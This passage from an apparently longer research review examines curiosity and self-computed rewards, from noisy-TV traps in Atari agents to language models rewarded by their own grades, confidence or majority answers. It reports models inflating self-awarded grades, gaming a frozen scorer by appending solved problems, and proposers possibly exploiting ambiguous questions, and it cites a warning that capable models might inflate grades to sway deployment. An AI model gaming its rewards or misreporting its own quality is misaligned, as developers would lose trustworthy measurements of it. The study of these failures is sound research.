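| Varied actions with GRM | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Prediction error with GRM | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

The changes were sometimes improvements. In DoorKey, where the agent has to find a key and unlock a door, all ten agents with the visit-count bonus learned the task, compared with eight of the ten without a bonus. On a larger version of the map, only agents with the visit-count bonus succeeded, in four of ten runs without GRM and six of ten with it. In FourRooms, however, five of the six bonuses lowered the average task reward, and heatmaps showed agents searching rooms too thoroughly instead of moving on to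 find the goal. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues conclude that the side effects of intrinsic rewards may be less undesirable than the literature suggests.

The divergence figures probably overstate the effect of the bonuses. In RedBlueDoors, the varied-actions bonus had a weight of one millionth, yet its divergence of 0.99 is the highest in the table. A bonus that small could hardly matter once the agent has earned a task reward. Much of the divergence may be ordinary variation between training runs, and the paper doesn't report how much two agents trained without a bonus differ. The researchers also tuned the weight for each map and method, which would tend to hide the harm a badly chosen weight can do.

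### Beyond one difficult game

In Atari games, the more basic problem may be that exploration bonuses often don't help. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, 2019) added several bonuses to the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, and trained every agent on 200 million frames. They mainly compared the bonuses with ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action it considers best and occasionally a random one.

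In *Montezuma's Revenge*, ε-greedy exploration did poorly, while the other methods consistently reached 2,500 points. An older bonus based on estimated visit counts reached about 5,000, and no newer bonus did better. But in five of six other hard games the bonuses did no better than ε-greedy, and in *Gravitar* they did clearly worse. In games that need little exploration, the visit-count bonus usually lowered the score, and prediction error and random network distillation only matched ε-greedy.

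The test was somewhat unfair to the bonuses. Taïga and colleagues tuned them only on *Montezuma's Revenge*, as was common practice, and their version of random network distillation lacked other techniques that had contributed to its original results. In the conference version, *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2020), they suggest that recent gains in *Montezuma's Revenge* may come more from changes in the agents' architecture than from better exploration, and that good results on one game may have obscured how quickly the field was progressing.

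The benchmark included sticky actions, the controller noise that had held Burda and colleagues' forward-prediction agent to 400 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Taïga and colleagues' agent with inverse-dynamics features scored at least 2,500 despite the same kind of noise. The experiments differed in features, learning algorithms and settings, so they don't show which difference led to the higher score.

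Later work by Jarrett and colleagues isolates the effect of noise better because it tests the same agent on the same game with and without controller noise. Without sticky actions, their baseline curiosity agent, BYOL-Explore, explored *Montezuma's Revenge* as well as their hindsight version did. With sticky actions, which repeated the previous action about one time in ten, BYOL-Explore stopped making progress almost at once, and adding the game score as a reward helped only slightly.

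Other curiosity rewards work despite this noise. *See, Hear, Explore* (2020) describes a reward for combinations of sights and sounds that the agent has not yet learned to associate. This reward depends less on predicting exactly what the next action will do. When actions were repeated with a probability of 25%, the agent's results followed much the same pattern as in the deterministic games.

### Traps that nobody installed

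Researchers have described only a few traps that were already part of an environment, and the clearest examples are in video games. In *Bank Heist*, an inverse-dynamics agent was trapped by banks and dynamite, which are ordinary parts of the game. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that the share of the maze the agent's car covered fell sharply just as the game score began to rise. The score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car as it drove in and out. When they subtracted predicted noise from the reward, the agent covered more of the maze but scored poorly.

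The same trap had kept BYOL-Explore's score low, so the game score is an unreliable sign of whether an agent is stuck. Burda and colleagues saw no noisy-TV effect in their Atari games, but they judged exploration largely by score and could have missed a similar trap.

Peter Whidden developed an agent to play *Pokémon Red* and rewarded it for screens whose pixels differed noticeably from those it had seen before. According to GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*, the reward broadly got the agent to explore, but the agent would also stare at the slight animation of water. *Playing Pokémon Red via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports agents exploiting particular rewards in this game, but those are cases of ordinary reward gaming rather than attraction to noise.

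*Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) found that an exploration bonus lowered the score in *Q\*bert* because the world model couldn't adapt quickly to a dramatic change in the game. Almost every state then earned nearly the same bonus, which gave the agent no guidance. Prediction-error curiosity failed here without the agent getting stuck in one place.

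An attraction to unpredictable events can help or hurt an agent, depending on whether those events happen to coincide with success at the task. OpenAI reports that a curious agent played *Bowling* better than agents trained directly on a simplified version of the score, probably because the scoreboard flashes in a hard-to-predict way after a strike. In *Pong*, a curious agent tried to prolong the game instead of winning it.

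Results from Atari and simulated control are weak evidence of how often an agent would get stuck when controlling a robot or browsing the web. A robot's camera picks up reflections, moving leaves and passing people, and many web pages change their advertisements every time they load.

### How to tell rare traps from hidden ones

Prediction-error rewards did well in a wide range of control tasks and in Craftax, so strong traps are evidently not everywhere. But *Bank Heist* has one that raised the score, and slight controller noise stopped an agent that otherwise explored *Montezuma's Revenge* well. Benchmarks that leave out such noise, or measure only the score, probably understate how much traps harm agents that rely on prediction error.

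*STORI* (2025), a benchmark that adds different kinds of randomness to Atari games, has some features a better test would need. Its variants of *Bank Heist* include one that replaces 30% of the agent's actions with random ones, one that moves the player to another city with a probability of 0.001, and one that hides city blocks in 75% of frames. But it measures the game scores of DreamerV3 and STORM, another world-model agent, and doesn't compare curiosity rewards.

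Designers of a curiosity test could measure the noise directly by restarting the simulator from the same state, repeating an action many times with different random numbers, and recording how widely the next observations scatter. This scatter gives the noise floor without a trained estimate. Dividing it by the agent's prediction error gives the share of the reward that comes from noise. In the two-room example, that share is 0% in the room and 100% at a television the agent has learned as well as it can.

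They would then train two agents that differ only in their reward, one with prediction error and the other with prediction error minus the measured noise. They would have to keep the weight on the bonus the same in every environment, since tuning it separately could hide a trap. They would compare the quality of the agents' world models on new tasks, as in Keller and colleagues' study, rather than game scores, which a trap can raise.

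Both readings predict a small difference between the two agents in the usual control tasks. Their predictions diverge for environments that reinforcement-learning researchers did not select, such as simulations based on footage from homes and streets, or copies of real websites with changing content. A much larger difference there would mean that the problem is hard to see in the usual benchmarks, whereas a small one across a broad sample would mean that ordinary environments seldom contain a serious trap.

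## Language models rewarded by their own judgements

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When researchers train it by reinforcement learning, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the reward usually depends on whether the final answer matches a known solution. Known solutions are expensive to collect, and the hardest problems may not have any. Some designs therefore compute the reward from the grade the model gives its own answer, its confidence, or how much its answers disagree. Like a curiosity reward, such a reward changes as training changes the model.

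### Grades the model gives itself

In the simplest design, the model writes an answer and then a grade g between 0 and 1 for that answer, and

reward = g

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* predicts the outcome by comparing honest grading with always writing 1, which always earns the maximum reward. If honest grades would average at most r, with r below 1, each honest grade lowers the model's reward by at least 1 − r on average, whatever the discount factor.

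The paper tested this with two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The tasks were deciding whether a film review is positive, solving single-digit arithmetic problems and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds. Some models received the true score as their reward, some graded themselves but still received the true score, and the rest received their own grade as their reward.

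On summaries, Llama's self-awarded reward rose to about 0.95 while its true score was about 0.05. When Llama was trained on the true score instead, that score reached about 0.20. The gap between the average grade and the average true score, which the paper calls grade inflation, was about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic too, but its accuracy was still 0.75.

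When the grades had no effect on the reward, inflation was around zero or negative for reviews and arithmetic, but still about 0.55 for summaries. Part of the inflation for summaries may come from the scoring. The true score was ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, and even a model trained on that score reached only about 0.20. A model that gave such a summary a grade of 0.75 would count as overconfident by 0.55, although a human reader might agree with the grade. The difference in inflation between the two conditions, about 0.37, is a better estimate of the reward's effect.

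The paper used REINFORCE, the algorithm in Turner's argument, and updated the model on the answer and the grade together. A poor summary followed by a grade of 1 is therefore reinforced as strongly as a good summary with the same grade. Once almost every grade is 1, the reward hardly differs from its running average, and training no longer favours good answers over bad ones. This can happen without the model understanding where its reward comes from.

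The paper calls the result wireheading. The reward function does reward a number at the end of the text, but the result fits Everitt and colleagues' definition of tampering better than it fits a model gaming a badly chosen reward by writing 1. The designer wanted an estimate of quality, and for reviews and arithmetic the grades were not inflated on average when they were unrewarded. Rewarding them spoiled a measurement that had worked tolerably well.

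The evidence that the reward caused the extra inflation is strong because the two self-grading conditions used the same prompts, but it covers only small models and a form of tampering that takes no skill. The paper warns that a more capable model might inflate grades even when those grades don't affect its reward, for example to influence whether its developers deploy it.

Self-assessment worked better in an experiment in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026). Models played Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target, and then judged their own solutions in response to a separate prompt. Around step 200, the rewards became less accurate as the model began to exploit its own verdicts, but their accuracy recovered while true performance kept rising. A model already trained to follow instructions improved from over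 60% to over 80%.

Checking a Countdown solution is much easier than finding one, which probably helped. That can't be the whole explanation, because grades also rose for single-digit arithmetic, where checking is just as easy as solving. Reinforcing the grade itself makes giving higher grades the most direct way to increase the reward. A design that reinforced only the solutions would remove that route.

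### Confidence as a reward

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward a model only for its confidence. Their method, Intuitor, uses a measure called self-certainty:

reward = −average of log₂(V × p(j))

Here V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary and p(j) is the probability the model gave to token j. The average covers every token in the vocabulary at every position in the answer. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a model that gives all four the same probability gets 0 bits. If it gives one token a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, it gets 0.62 bits. If it gives one token 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, it gets 2.99 bits.

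The model writes several answers to each problem, and training reinforces those with more self-certainty than the average for that problem. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, after training on mathematics problems.

| Reward | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH500 (harder mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
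| Matching the known solution | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Matching the model's most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |

Rewarding a model for its own confidence worked nearly as well as training it with known solutions in mathematics, and better in programming. Some of the improvement came from learning to respond properly. A smaller model's score on GSM8K rose from 0.2% to 71.1%, but before training it had answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense.

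Every token a language model writes becomes part of the input for its next prediction, so it can make its own inputs predictable without the delusion box that Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeker uses. If it repeats itself, the next token is easy to predict. Zhao and colleagues saw an extreme case when they rewarded a model for low entropy, another measure of confidence. After a few updates, the model produced the same character whatever the prompt.

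The comparison is limited because unfounded certainty would lower the prediction-seeker's reward, whereas nothing checks a language model's confidence. The language model can therefore also earn more reward by becoming surer of a wrong answer.

The reward formula determines which kind of text scores highest. If the reward is the probability of the whole answer, ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each score about 0.35 and a hundred score about 0.00003, so the model gets more reward for short answers. Using the geometric mean of the token probabilities removes this penalty but rewards padding with predictable tokens. Adding ninety tokens with a probability of 0.999 each to the ten-token answer raises its mean from 0.9 to about 0.989.

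He and colleagues found both failures when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with five different rewards. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made the answers too short, and two entropy-based rewards made them repetitive. Self-certainty and agreement with the majority answer lasted longest. They declined gradually but did not collapse during one pass through the training problems.

They also tuned four training settings, and nearly every combination eventually made the model worse. With the most stable combination, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through 17,000 problems. Zhao and colleagues trained the model in the table for 58 steps, about one pass through 7,500 problems, so their good results don't rule out a later collapse.

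### Whether to freeze the scorer

The designer could stop a model from influencing its own reward by calculating the confidence with a frozen copy of the original model. Zhao and colleagues tried this, and the model learned to exploit the copy around step 100. It added a second, already solved problem to its answer, which raised the score while accuracy collapsed. In the same test, this didn't happen when the confidence was calculated with the model in training, so that the reward changed as the model did.

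Adding the solved problem is gaming, because the frozen scorer works as designed and only its input is misleading. When the model scores its own text, training changes both what it writes and how it scores that text. To help separate these effects, an additional experiment changed Intuitor's update, which normally treats the confidence scores as fixed and makes better-scoring answers more likely. The changed update could also raise the scores directly by altering the model's predictions, and accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

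The variant is closer to tampering, because each update adjusts the scorer to give higher scores, though the training algorithm does this without the model having to choose it. There is good evidence that confidence rewards can fail in small models, since training failed in repeatable ways with several rewards and model families, but there is much less evidence about large models.

### Agreement with the majority

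The majority reward needs no confidence formula. The model answers a question several times, and

reward = 1 if the answer matches the most common one, otherwise 0

He and colleagues show that each idealised update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a fixed factor, whether that answer is right or wrong. If an answer starts at 60% and its odds double each time, it rises to 75%, then 86%, then 92%. They also used an entropy-based reward to train a model separately on each of 25 problems. For 22 of them, training only made the model surer of its original answer, and for the other 3 it changed whether the answer was right.

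This explains why the reward helps models that are usually right when they are confident. The time a model takes to collapse under the majority reward may also predict how much it will gain from training on known solutions. Among seven models, those that took longer to collapse later gained more from that training.

Stability also depends on the number of training problems. After 600 steps, models trained on 32 or 128 problems were stable, while those trained on 512 or more gave answers that had become more consistent but less accurate. In one test, training on 32 problems improved performance on other problems even though almost every initial majority answer was wrong. He and colleagues think small training sets change the model only locally.

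Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes a more exact explanation. Suppose each problem has two possible answers, and the model's leaning on problem i is

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

where uᵢ affects only that problem, v affects all of them, and λ is the strength of the shared effect. A preference for one output token would be an example of v. With N problems, each uᵢ receives only 1/N of the training, so the individual answers take longer to settle as N grows. But v receives the votes from every problem, and its growth rate doesn't depend on N. A larger training set therefore gives a small shared preference more time to grow before the separate answers become firm. Above a critical number of problems, the model ends up giving the same answer to all of them.

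Simulations confirmed that this critical number falls to roughly a quarter of its value when λ doubles. In a small neural network, removing the shared effect prevented collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. However, the theory's predictions for individual networks were no better than predicting collapse every time. This preprint from October 2026 has a single author and doesn't test the mechanism in a full-sized language model.

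### Questions with no settled answer

Confidence rewards encourage a model to settle on answers. Another design pays for uncertainty, using a proposer that writes questions and a solver that answers them. R-Zero, a method from 2025, rewards the proposer when the solver's answers disagree. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) gives the formula as

reward = 1 − 2 × |p − 1/2|

where p is the share of the solver's answers that match the most common one. An even split earns 1 and a unanimous vote earns 0. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) uses a cruder rule, paying 1 unless all the answers match or none do.

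A question with a split vote is meant to be neither too easy nor too hard for the solver. But a question can also split the vote because it has no settled answer. For example, the proposer might write, "A drawer holds one red sock and one blue sock. Anna takes one without looking. What colour is it?"

| Training round | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable question, share of the top answer | 50% | 80% | 95% |
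| Learnable question, proposer's reward | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Sock question, share of the top answer | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Sock question, proposer's reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the vote stays split, the sock question is a noisy TV. It keeps giving the proposer the highest reward, and the solver learns nothing from it.

A solver trained on its own majority answers might not stay undecided, though. If "red" gets six votes out of ten by chance, training makes "red" more likely. In Ding's model, training has no average effect when the votes are exactly even, but any lead grows. The solver would become confident about Anna's sock for no reason, and the proposer's reward for that question would disappear. Television static can't become predictable in this way, because the agent's learning doesn't change it.

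R-Zero penalises repetition, so the proposer would need new ambiguous questions to keep earning rewards. But *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes the penalty as based on BLEU, which measures shared wording. Unanswerable questions about socks, lotteries and unnamed cities could share few words and so largely avoid the penalty.

The trap lasts longer when the correct answer depends on something the solver can't see. In *WIST* (2026), the proposer reads a document and writes questions with answers, and the solver has to answer without the document. The proposer's reward is highest when the solver is right half the time. If the proposer asked whether each new document had an even number of words, the answers would be easy to check, but the solver could only guess and would be right about half the time. *WIST* penalises invalid questions, so its filter might reject this one, but a filter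 that only checked whether answers were valid would not.

### What proposers have done so far

No published experiment seems to show a proposer learning to write ambiguous questions because they earn high rewards. The closest evidence concerns R-Zero, which uses majority answers as training labels. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) cites findings that the accuracy of these labels fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds, and that the model got worse after the third. Ambiguous questions could cause this, but so could questions that are merely too hard for the solver. Researchers could tell the two apart by having people check whether each question has exactly one answer.

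*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that a sufficiently capable proposer has several winning strategies that teach the solver nothing useful, and that one of them also applies to *Absolute Zero* (2025). *Absolute Zero* trains one model as both proposer and solver, rewards the proposer for tasks the solver can learn from, and uses an environment to validate each task. For programming tasks, the environment can run the code to determine the right answer. This should exclude the sock question, but a task with a definite answer can still be useless as practice.

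Other filters vary in what they can catch. *Learning What to Practice* gives no reward for badly formatted questions, but the sock question is correctly formatted, so it would pass. *Tempo-Zero* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about videos, acknowledges that freely worded questions can be ambiguous, so its proposer must build each question on a criterion that fixes the answer. A program then checks the result before the solver sees it. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives the proposer human-written examples, then keeps tasks of medium difficulty. The examples may discourage ambiguity, but selecting for medium difficulty favours questions that split the vote.

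Selvendran and Zhang add a reward for disagreement between three solvers. Compared with the original method, their solver scored an average of 1.34 percentage points higher on competition mathematics and 0.60 points lower on GSM8K. They tested one round and did not examine ambiguous questions.

This version compares only each solver's most common answer, so it loses the protection against noise that disagreement between world models can give. If all three solvers are evenly split between red and blue, they are equally uncertain, but their most common answers will differ about three times in four. A two-to-one split among those answers earns a reward of about 0.58, so the sock question would earn about 0.43 on average. Comparing the full vote shares instead would bring that average close to zero.

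Another option is to reward improvement. He and colleagues mention CPMobius, which rewards the proposer according to changes in the solver's performance. If that performance is measured on problems with known answers, guessing Anna's sock should bring no lasting reward.

Asking an ambiguous question counts as gaming the reward, because the solver still answers and the program still counts the votes as intended. The proposer's questions also train the solver, so they influence the proposer's later rewards. R-Zero freezes the solver while it trains the proposer, which keeps that influence out of each update. The incentive to game the reward follows directly from its formula, but there is only weak evidence that trained proposers do this.

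### Search agents and misplaced certainty

Information gain appears in language models as a reward for useful searches. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, let a model answer a question several times with and without a retrieved document. They group answers that mean the same thing and estimate the probability of each group. The natural reward is

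uncertainty without the document − uncertainty with it

This gives no reward for noise that leaves the model's uncertainty unchanged, but it can reward a document that misleads the model. Suppose the model is evenly split between two answers, and a false document makes it 95% sure of the wrong one. Its uncertainty falls from 1 bit to about 0.29, so the reward for the search is 0.71 bits. The guarantees for information gain assume an agent that updates its beliefs correctly, and Hu and colleagues accept that language models don't.

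They therefore train the model with a different reward:

log₂(probability of the correct answer with the document ÷ its probability without the document)

The false document now earns log₂(0.05/0.5), or about −3.3 bits. Combining this reward with one for the final answer improved average accuracy by up to 5.4% over strong search-based methods. Computing this reward requires the correct answer during training, so it depends on the labels that self-computed rewards were meant to replace.
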